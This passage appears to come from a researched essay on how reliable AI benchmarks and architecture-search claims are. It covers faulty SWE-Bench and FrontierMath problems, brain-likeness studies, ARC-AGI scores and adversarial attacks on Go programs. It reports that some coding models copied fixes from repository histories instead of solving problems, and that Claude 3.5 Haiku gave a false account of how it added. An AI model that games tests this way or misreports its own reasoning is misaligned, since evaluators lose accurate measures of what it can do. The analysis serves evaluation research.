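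The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of the full set. A system that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6 per cent, only slightly above the best score at the time. Beyond that point, higher scores would increasingly reflect a system's ability to guess or remember what the tests required.

OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct work. Most tests that accept bad work would belong to the 362 problems it didn't audit. The audit therefore can't show whether faulty tests lowered scores overall.

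#### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. Human-supervised software agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, put the share of unsolvable problems at 15 to 24 per cent. This estimate is lower partly because a broken problem can still be solvable.

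This audit did look for tests that check too little and so let incomplete repairs pass. The agents found this fault in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, and the engineers found it in 9.4 per cent.

The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the problems are broken, a system that solved only the sound ones could score at most 70 per cent, so at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken problems. Weak tests probably can't explain all of those points. By the engineers' count, a system needed 14.4 points from broken problems to reach 80.3 per cent, and weak tests could account for only 9.4. The rest must come from problems the system passed even though the test required something unstated or the description was misleading.

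Some of these passes may be due to guessing and others to copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models found solutions in the projects' recorded histories instead of solving the problems.

#### FrontierMath

Epoch AI estimated that about one in 20 of its FrontierMath problems had errors, after a second group of mathematicians reviewed a random sample. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent in all, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In the hardest group, it changed or removed 19 of the 50 problems.

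Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. We would expect this if most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, lowering every system's score without particularly favouring any one system.

The direction of the error depends on the kind of fault.

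| Fault | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|
| The answer key is wrong | Lowers them |
| The tests demand an unstated detail or an extra function | Lowers them, but less for systems that have seen the original solution |
| The description points towards the wrong behaviour | Lowers them |
| The tests check only part of the task | Raises them |
| The answer is in the training data or within reach during the test | Raises them |

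Faults that lower scores can make a search choose the wrong design, even though they can't make a bad design look good. For example, a test that requires the original programmer's function name favours systems that imitate human programmers or have read that programmer's code. The 2023 proposal is supposed to accept any design that gets results, however it works, but such tests reject results reached in an unexpected way.

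Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail, including the results of checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. A search could use the second score to check its winning design. If the design leads on the full benchmark but not on the cleaner subset, its advantage probably comes from faults in the benchmark.

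### Other tasks

Even clean, fresh questions show only how well a design does one kind of task. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019), Kornblith, Shlens and Le took 16 networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on 12 other collections of photographs. The networks that did better on ImageNet usually did better on the other collections too, with a correlation of 0.96.

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann reached a much less encouraging result in *Is it Enough to Optimize CNN Architectures on ImageNet?* (2021). They sampled 500 designs from one broad family of image networks and trained them on ImageNet and eight other datasets from a wide range of applications. A design's performance depended heavily on the dataset. On some datasets, the designs that did better on ImageNet tended to do worse.

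The two studies measured different things. In the 2019 comparison, each network kept what it had learned from more than a million ImageNet photographs. A network that had learned to recognise fur, wheels and edges had a head start on the next collection, regardless of its design. The correlation was weaker when Kornblith and colleagues trained the networks from scratch. Tuggener and colleagues always trained from scratch, so their results are better evidence about architecture.

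The choice of tasks also mattered. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while many practical problems have only a few, and a design that distinguishes 120 breeds of dog well may have no advantage at spotting damage in a power line. Tuggener and colleagues found that versions of ImageNet with fewer categories predicted results on the other collections considerably better than the full version did. Researchers can therefore sometimes improve a search's benchmark by making it more like the tasks that matter, but only if they know what those tasks are.

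*NAS-Bench-360* (Tu, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) tested search methods rather than finished designs. Its ten tasks included some that are unusual for image networks, such as analysing heart recordings and predicting protein structure. Several modern search methods did well on some tasks and extremely badly on others. Developers had refined the methods and the sets of possible designs mainly on ordinary photographs, so the good results on photographs came partly from human choices that suited that kind of image.

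These studies support the 2023 commenter, who insisted on a broad test bench. DiscoRL's learning rule did well on games outside its training set, which gives some reason to think that selecting on many tasks can help. But in the image studies, just switching from one kind of picture to another could reverse the ranking of designs. A system that led on a hundred kinds of computer-graded task might still do badly on a kind the designers left out.

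### Larger networks and other code

A design's advantage can also disappear when another team builds it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues implemented many published improvements to the transformer in one shared codebase and trained the resulting models under the same conditions. Most of the improvements made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were mostly small changes or changes originally developed in the same codebase.

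The likely explanation is that published gains often depend on details of the original program, such as settings that the inventors tuned for their own design but not for its rival. Some of the failed changes might also have worked with new settings. Either way, a search that runs in one framework, as the 2023 proposal would, may choose designs that suit that framework. This would do no harm if people used the winning design in the same framework, but it would not show that the design was better in general.

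#### Changes in rank with size

Tay and colleagues trained ten kinds of network at many sizes for *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) and found that the best one could change with size. A search that tests most of its candidates at small sizes may therefore miss the designs that work best at large ones.

Suppose design A gets 40 per cent of questions wrong at 10 million parameters, and each tenfold increase in size cuts its errors by 10 per cent. Design B starts at 42 per cent, but each tenfold increase cuts its errors by 15 per cent.

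| Parameters | Errors, design A | Errors, design B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| 100 million | 36.0% | 35.7% |
| 1 billion | 32.4% | 30.3% |
| 10 billion | 29.2% | 25.8% |

A search at 10 million parameters would discard B, even though B is clearly better at 10 billion. Training each candidate at two small sizes would show that B improves faster with size. This works only if the scores are precise enough to measure the difference in slope and if the trend continues, which can be confirmed only by training some large networks.

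Architecture here includes training methods such as optimizers, the rules that turn a network's errors into changes in its weights. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen and colleagues compared ten of them. Earlier papers had claimed that some new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. When the researchers tuned all ten with equal care, the speedups were smaller, and they shrank as the networks grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A search that tested only small networks would have been right that these optimizers help, but it would have overestimated how much they help larger networks.

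ASI-ARCH partially tests small-scale screening in a real search. About 70 per cent of the designs that its developers moved up from the smallest size still counted as state of the art by the team's standard. That is reasonably good, but the developers moved up only designs that had done well, so nobody knows how many of the rejected ones would have overtaken them. To find out, researchers would have to train a random sample of the rejects at the larger size, which would take as much compute per design as training the promoted ones.

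#### Changes in the test software

For systems built on language models, changing the harness can shift scores by more than the differences a search is trying to measure. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, published by The Decoder, describes an analysis by Epoch AI in which changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On a set of difficult science questions, GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent when some companies ran it and below 40 per cent when others did, because of faults such as cut-off answers and wrongly transmitted settings.

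By comparison, the best ASI-ARCH design beat its starting design by less than one point. A search can avoid some of this noise by testing every candidate with the same harness, but that harness may suit some candidates better than others. Repeating the final comparison in two or three harnesses would show whether the winner's lead depends on the choice of harness.

### What each retest can detect

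| Retest | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions of the same kind | Memorised answers and adaptation to the old questions, if a control rules out a change in difficulty | Abilities that neither set of questions requires |
| Audit of questions and solutions | Wrong answers, unfair tests, weak tests and copied work | Sound questions that measure the wrong ability |
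| Other tasks | Designs that suit only the kind of task used in the search | Failures on tasks that nobody included |
| Larger networks | Advantages that shrink or reverse with size | Good designs that the search has already rejected |
| Other code and harnesses | Gains that depend on one team's software or settings | Faults that all the versions share |

Fresh questions would be the easiest of these to build into the 2023 proposal, since its tasks already come in many variations. But a program that generates variations of a faulty task will keep generating faulty questions, so people would still have to audit the task itself. The FrontierMath errors suggest that auditing is hard even for experts, and that it gets harder as the questions get more difficult. To retest on other tasks, the designers would have to keep some kinds of task out of the search entirely. Each time they used the results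 to revise the search, it would begin to select for those tasks too, and they would need new kinds.

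## Comparisons of how machines and humans solve tasks

Retests show whether a design's success carries over to new conditions, but not how it gets its answers. According to the proposal, the method shouldn't matter, because a general intelligence doesn't need human cognitive mechanisms. Researchers can check part of that claim by measuring how closely machines resemble people, or other primates, as the machines get better at a task. If high performance required a humanlike mechanism, the best machines would all have it. So when performance rises and a resemblance falls, the task probably doesn't require that kind of resemblance. A growing resemblance is harder to interpret, because the task may require it or it may be a side effect of similar training.

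### Vision networks and the visual system

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons do in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area that primates use to recognise objects. For some years, more accurate networks also predicted the neurons' activity better. This suggested that engineers who aimed only for accuracy would copy the visual system without meaning to.

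The trend did not last. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared which parts of a photograph people and networks use to recognise an object. Their human data came from online games in which players mark the parts that help someone recognise the object. They then calculated which pixels most affected the decisions of 84 networks and compared these maps with the human ones. A score of 100 per cent means that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

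A network called DenseNet121 had the best match, at 38 per cent. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network on ImageNet at 85.8 per cent, reached only 22 per cent, the same as a network that was 63 per cent accurate. Half of the networks did no better than using the same average map, which mostly marks the centre of the picture, for every photograph.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found a similar decline with recordings from monkeys. They used 135 networks to predict the activity of 95 IT neurons, and the more accurate networks tended to predict it less well. A network with an accuracy of 74.3 per cent predicted the activity as well as one with an accuracy of 84.9 per cent. Each of the two monkeys saw only 14 photographs, but three larger sets of recordings showed the same decline.

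Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) later reviewed this work in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* and put the turning point at an ImageNet accuracy of about 70 per cent. They think the newer networks have found strategies of their own, such as relying on backgrounds and textures. Some of these may be real visual skills and others shortcuts that work only on ImageNet. Either way, a search selecting on ImageNet accuracy would have moved away from the primate visual system after that point.

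Training a network to use human strategies can improve its accuracy, even though it can reach high accuracy without them. Fel and colleagues also trained networks to attend to the places that people had marked. For one transformer, agreement with people rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and accuracy improved by about 4 per cent. The marks gave the network extra information about each photograph, which may explain the improvement.

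#### Behaviour and brain activity

Machines can also come to behave like people without matching the brain more closely. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. They measured how well each one predicted neural activity in several visual areas, and how often it confused the same objects that primates confuse. The results followed two curves:

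- Behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)
- Neural activity: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

Here S is the match with primates, where 1 is the best possible, and C is the computing used in training, in units of 10^13 operations. The first curve approaches a perfect match, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computing. The second never gets above 0.48. If the curves hold, a sufficiently large network would make the same mistakes as a primate, but its internal activity would match a primate's only about half as well as possible.

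Gokce and Schrimpf found that the neural match levels off, while Linsley and colleagues found that it falls. The results may differ because Linsley and colleagues used networks that many teams had trained in different ways, including on huge collections of pictures from the internet.

#### Newer measurements

More recent studies, most based on human brain scans, give a less consistent picture. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports that the vision models that best match the brain also tend to resemble each other and to generalise better. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) is about using brain activity to work out what a person is seeing. Larger vision models seemed to offer no advantage when researchers used their final layers, but did better with middle layers. The choice of layer can't explain the decline in the monkey data,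 because Linsley and colleagues used the best-matching layer of each network.

The measures may also be too crude. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), a family of models that learn from video matched human visual cortex best, but very different models got effectively equal scores. On one of the two measures, the top models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brains did. These models had reached the ceiling of the test, but that does not show that they work exactly like brains.

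The decline therefore isn't a general rule. Still, the older studies show that accuracy on ImageNet can rise by ten points without a closer match to IT neurons or human attention, so sorting photographs doesn't require such a match. This is much weaker evidence about general intelligence, which may need mechanisms that sorting photographs does not.

### Language models and reading times

For language, researchers often compare a model's predictions with the time people spend on each word. People slow down at unexpected words. A model's measure of unexpectedness is called surprisal:

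surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word that the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Early studies found that the better a model predicted the next word, the better its surprisals fitted reading times.

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the opposite for newer models. It compared 17 models from three families with the reading times of 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In each family, the smallest model, with about 125 million parameters, fitted the reading times best, and each step up in size made the fit worse. The largest of the 17 models had 66 billion parameters.

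Large models are trained on so much text that they can predict names and other specific words that surprise people. Suppose an article names a small-town mayor. A large model that has retained details from similar articles may give the name a surprisal of 2 bits, while a small one gives it 10. Most readers have never heard of the mayor and slow down at the name, as the small model's higher surprisal predicts.

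Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that surprisal from most models fits human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny amount by the standards of modern language models. With more training, the fit gets worse. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the possibility that this happens because the models had already seen the texts used in the reading experiments.

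#### What reading times measure

The decline may have more to do with reading times than with the models. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that reading times mainly reflect simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. Readers usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word and have to start planning the next eye movement before that time is up, often too soon to have worked out the meaning of the whole sentence. Across three families of models and two sets of eye-tracking data, the models whose predictions were closest to these simple statistics generally fitted reading times best.

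If this is right, a large model fits worse because it uses more of the context than people can use in a quarter of a second. It could still resemble a person who has had time to think. Michaelov and Levy note that stronger models predict some other signs of language processing better. But their explanation doesn't cover the result in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025), which reports the same decline with brain scans. These scans pick up activity over several seconds, so they should include slower processing.

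The direction of the trend also depends on the text. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on the same Chinese text and compared them with three sets of eye-tracking data. For a detective novel, the largest model improved the prediction of total reading time more than twice as much as the smallest did. For short passages in the style of Wikipedia, it improved the prediction less than a third as much as the smallest did. For news reports, a medium-sized model did best. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) found that the medium version of GPT-2 consistently beat the small one on a 2025 English dataset with a very large number of readers.

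Some evidence also suggests that people and models resemble each other in slower thinking. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people with models that work through a problem before answering. In abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for some evidence, people and models appear to put more effort into the same problems. This doesn't show that they solve the problems in the same way, because two systems can find the same problems hard for different reasons.

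### Similar structures that nobody copied

A search by benchmark score could arrive at humanlike designs if they scored well. There is some evidence that capable AI systems and brains end up with similar structures even when nobody copies the brain.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, describes a search with the opposite goal to the 2023 proposal's. An evolutionary program varied the designs of image networks and kept those whose activity best matched that of the visual system, regardless of how well they recognised anything. The networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing, yet the winners matched the brain better than networks trained to classify pictures. The designs that best matched the later stages of the visual system became competitive classifiers after training.

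So selecting for resemblance led to capable designs, though apparently not to better ones than engineers had already found by other means. The search covered only convolutional networks, whose inventors had borrowed ideas from the visual cortex, and it might not have worked among a wider range of designs.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study that looked for language areas in 18 language models with a method neuroscientists use on people. Each model had units that responded selectively to language. Disabling them damaged the model's language far more than disabling random units did, and their activity was closer to that of the human language network than random units' activity was.

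#### A workspace in Claude

Machines and humans also share a more surprising similarity in flexible reasoning. According to global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it and the person can talk about it.

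In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started with information that the model could put into words. For each layer ℓ of the network, they calculated

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the model's list of numbers at layer ℓ for word t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer for the same word or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list alters the second. E is the average over many positions in a thousand texts, which removes effects that occur in only one context. J_ℓ and the model's output step together turn a layer's activity into a ranking of the words that the activity makes the model likely to output.

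The researchers called the information they found this way the J-space. It did more than prepare words for output. When they asked the model to compute 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello. But it continued the passage in Spanish, so its automatic writing apparently didn't depend on the J-space.

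The J-space also has some of the structure the theory predicts. It works mainly in the middle layers, holds little at a time, and has unusually wide connections to the rest of the network. Removing its strongest contents left most basic abilities intact but impaired flexible reasoning.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, consider this work a landmark. Anthropic invited them to comment and says in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that their theory inspired much of the work. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) also lists important differences between Claude and the brain. The brain keeps information in its workspace by sending signals in loops, while Claude processes each word in a single pass through its layers.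 Their theory also predicts specialised workspace neurons in the brain, which researchers have yet to confirm, while in Claude the same units carry workspace information and everything else. Later analyses suggested that the J-space holds about six distinct ideas at once, while most estimates for human working memory are three or four.

Neither the network's design nor its training required such a workspace, so its appearance suggests that a search could find useful features of the mind without aiming for them. But Claude learned from text that people wrote, so it may have picked up human habits of reasoning. If a system that learned without human text also developed a workspace, that would be better evidence that flexible reasoning needs one.

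#### Adding without carrying

The same kind of model can also use methods quite different from people's. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. At school, people learn to add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry 1. Claude uses two processes in parallel. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. The method works whenever the estimate is off by less than five.

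When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Dehaene and Naccache point out that people also give false accounts of their own thinking, so this failure is rather humanlike. Anyone testing a candidate design therefore can't rely on asking the system how it works.

### Taking apart a brain-inspired design

Even when engineers imitate the brain, their design may work for other reasons. Researchers can check this with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of a system and test it again.

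*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network of only 27 million parameters that its developers called brain-inspired. It has two modules that exchange information. One changes slowly and is supposed to plan, while the other works quickly on details. The developers trained the network on about 1,000 examples and reported a score of 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's puzzles in which a system has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Many far larger language models scored lower at the time.

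ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, first tried the model on puzzles that were not public, where it scored 32 per cent. It then took the design apart in a 2025 analysis called *The hidden drivers of HRM's performance on ARC-AGI*, with these results:

- Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, without any tuning, cost only about 5 points.
- The model feeds its result back into itself and tries to improve it. Going from no such refinement to a single round added about 13 points.
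- The developers had trained the model on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, which the rules allowed. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, with no other puzzles, it still scored 31 per cent on the public puzzles, compared with 41 per cent after full training.

Most of the score therefore came from repeated refinement and learning the particular puzzles in the test. The hierarchical design the model is named after contributed little. The third result also affects how general the model can be, because the model must train on a puzzle's examples before it can attempt that puzzle.

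Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, an AI researcher, then simplified the design and dropped the biological justification. Her Tiny Recursive Model replaces the two modules with one two-layer network that it applies repeatedly, and it did better than the larger original.

| Model | Parameters | Score that its developers reported | Score on ARC Prize's unpublished puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40% | 32% |
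| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 40% |

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, also describes CompressARC, which scored between 20 and 34 per cent with only 76,000 parameters. Its design is based on data compression theory and has no biological rationale.

Designers could still learn something from the brain. Brains also process information in loops, and *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses in which the original model's gains came largely from this recurrence. The Tiny Recursive Model kept the recurrence and removed the hierarchy. Brains have both features, and only experiments could show that recurrence was useful and hierarchy mostly dispensable.

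This supports the 2023 proposal in one respect. A search that tested designs with and without each module could have shown that the hierarchy added little, and the scoring rule's penalty for complicated designs would have favoured the smaller model. But the search's library would have had to include repeated refinement. The search would also have given both models higher scores for learning the test puzzles, unless its designers had ruled that out.

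### Correct answers by unreliable methods

#### Go programs

A system that works differently from people may also fail in situations that people wouldn't think to test. Since 2017, the best Go programs have been far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to find weaknesses in one of them, KataGo. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

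Human amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go. It beat KataGo by getting it to build a large group of stones in a ring, which the attacker then slowly surrounded. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to save the group, although an ordinary player would have seen the danger. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs.

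KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, so it had probably met few opponents who played like this. Ordinary benchmarks also include few such cases. If the weakness comes up in one normal game out of 10,000 and always makes the program lose, it lowers the program's winning rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice. But an opponent who knows how to create the position can exploit the weakness in nearly every game. A system's average score can therefore be accurate for a set of tasks but a poor guide to how the system would do against someone who picks the tasks.

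*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, including replacing the program's usual kind of network with a transformer. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. An architecture search might therefore not have helped, even if its score had included resistance to such attacks.

#### Unintended rules on puzzles

A correct answer can also come from the wrong rule. Suppose each example in a puzzle contains a large blue shape and a small red one, and the answer keeps only the large one. Language models usually receive these grids as text, with blue written as 1 and red as 2. A model might infer that it should keep the shape with the lower number. It would solve the puzzle if the large shape in the test grid were blue again, and fail if the colours were swapped.

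*Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?* (Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules that people and several leading models of the time gave for their answers to puzzles. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles built around basic ideas such as "inside" and "same". Human judges decided whether each rule captured the intended idea. When the puzzles came as text, the best models' answers were about as accurate as people's, but the models' rules relied on superficial features considerably more often.

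With pictures instead of text, the models' answers were much worse, but many of their rules were still right, and they often failed only in applying them. The score therefore understated their grasp of the ideas, whereas with text it had overstated it. This evidence is limited because a model may not have used the rule it states, as the addition example shows. A better test would use task variants in which the intended and unintended rules give different answers.

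An unintended rule isn't always bad. If a puzzle's examples fit two rules equally well, the designer's rule is correct only by convention. Preferring the same rules as people matters when they rely on the system to understand what they mean, as they are likely to do often when they assign it work.

### Humanlike and robust systems

Being humanlike and being robust are different properties, so these failures don't show that a general intelligence has to think like a person. A system is humanlike if it gets its answers the way people do, and robust if it keeps working when conditions change, including when someone is trying to make it fail. A pocket calculator is very robust at addition but doesn't add the way a person does. A perfect copy of human vision would be humanlike, but optical illusions would fool it.

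The two properties may still tend to occur together. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) describes a study by Hoak and colleagues of 118 vision models, in which the more humanlike models were usually better at resisting tiny changes to a picture chosen by an attacker to mislead them. However, the relationship was complicated and depended on how the researchers measured resemblance. Humanlike models may be more resistant because people have to recognise things in all kinds of conditions, so human strategies tend to work despite small changes.

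Adding brain resemblance to the benchmark score would therefore be an indirect way of selecting for robustness. It would also be a poor one, since very different models can match the brain nearly equally well, and a search could raise the match without making the systems it finds any more reliable. It would make more sense to test robustness directly, by training an attacker against each finalist, as the Go researchers did, and seeing how easily it finds a weakness. This would take too much computation to do for every candidate, and failing to find a weakness wouldn't prove that there are none. But it would reveal some failures that a larger set of ordinary tasks would miss, whether or not the system thinks like a person.

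## The ARC-AGI tests, 2019 to 2026

Making every task new is another way to expose a system that has learned only its test. François Chollet used this idea in 2019 to build the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. He thought developers could train systems to do well on familiar tasks, so he wanted tasks that nobody could prepare for and that required only the basic knowledge people share. The benchmark has since had two successors, and AI systems have come close to the maximum score on all three versions.

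### A puzzle and a game

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. For example, the first grid of each pair might contain green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grid, the black cells inside the closed outlines are yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second one, with every cell correct. A person needs to know what an object is and what "inside" means, but needs no language or facts. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

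ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one from the earlier test.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the aim. In a game called s5i5, for example, clicking on some cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured parts. A new player has to find out what each cell does, work out what would complete the level, and plan the moves.

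ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces notes that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, made while playing this game. One note, "14+=(59,11)", records where to click to lengthen the part with colour number 14. Another is a plan to extend one part, retract a second and then shorten the first again.

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the designers kept the games new. They avoided letters, numbers and similarities to existing video games. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with exceptions for the easy opening levels.

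Of the 135 games, 25 are public. These are deliberately easier and omit many of the ideas in the others. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and reserves the remaining 55 for its competition.

### How ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each completed level it is

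(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the system's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished the level. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1 per cent.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fifth and fails the sixth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × ¼) / 21, or about 54 per cent. ARC Prize averages these results over all the games. Computation doesn't count as an action, so a system can do any amount of it before each move.

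ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed, so the claim doesn't mean that a typical person can complete them all. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90 per cent, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The average can be this low because people who give up on a level get nothing for it, while the baseline includes only those who finished.

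### Seven years of scores

The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles.

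AI systems at first scored lower on ARC-AGI-2. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to customers scored 3 per cent in May 2025. By the end of the year, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent for a system that Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3 fell faster. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.37 per cent as the best score at its launch. The baseline was then the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize's revised paper of April uses the easier baseline described above and gives a best score of 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. These were the later records on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's own harness:

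| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9 per cent for it with a different harness.

### What raised the scores

#### Synthetic puzzles

A developer can prepare a model for unknown puzzles by generating many similar ones. The model invents puzzles, solves them and checks the answers, and the developer then trains it on the successful reasoning. With millions of puzzles, most of the test would resemble something the model had already seen. The winning team in the 2025 competition used synthetic puzzles together with test-time training, in which a model trains on the worked examples of the puzzle it is about to solve. The team scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but the score doesn't show how much each technique contributed.

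ARC Prize believes that leading commercial models also trained on large numbers of such puzzles, whether or not their developers were aiming at the benchmark. Its evidence includes Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on one task, in which the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. It had received the grids as numbers and had not been told that they came from ARC-AGI or which number stood for which colour. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but it doesn't show how much that data raised its score, since the colour code has been public for years.

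#### Search over programs

The 2020 winner searched by brute force through combinations of human-written operations, such as rotating a shape. These operations resemble the module library in the 2023 proposal, but the search was for a program that solves one puzzle, not for the design of a system that could solve any puzzle.

Later search programs generated better guesses. SOAR, which won a 2025 ARC Prize award, trained a language model on the records of its own searches and solved up to 52 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that an evolutionary search with no neural network scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with the 2025 competition winner's system, their program scored 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard. This suggests that search added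 about seven points to the winner's 24 per cent, though the two figures may come from different sets of puzzles.

#### Repeated refinement

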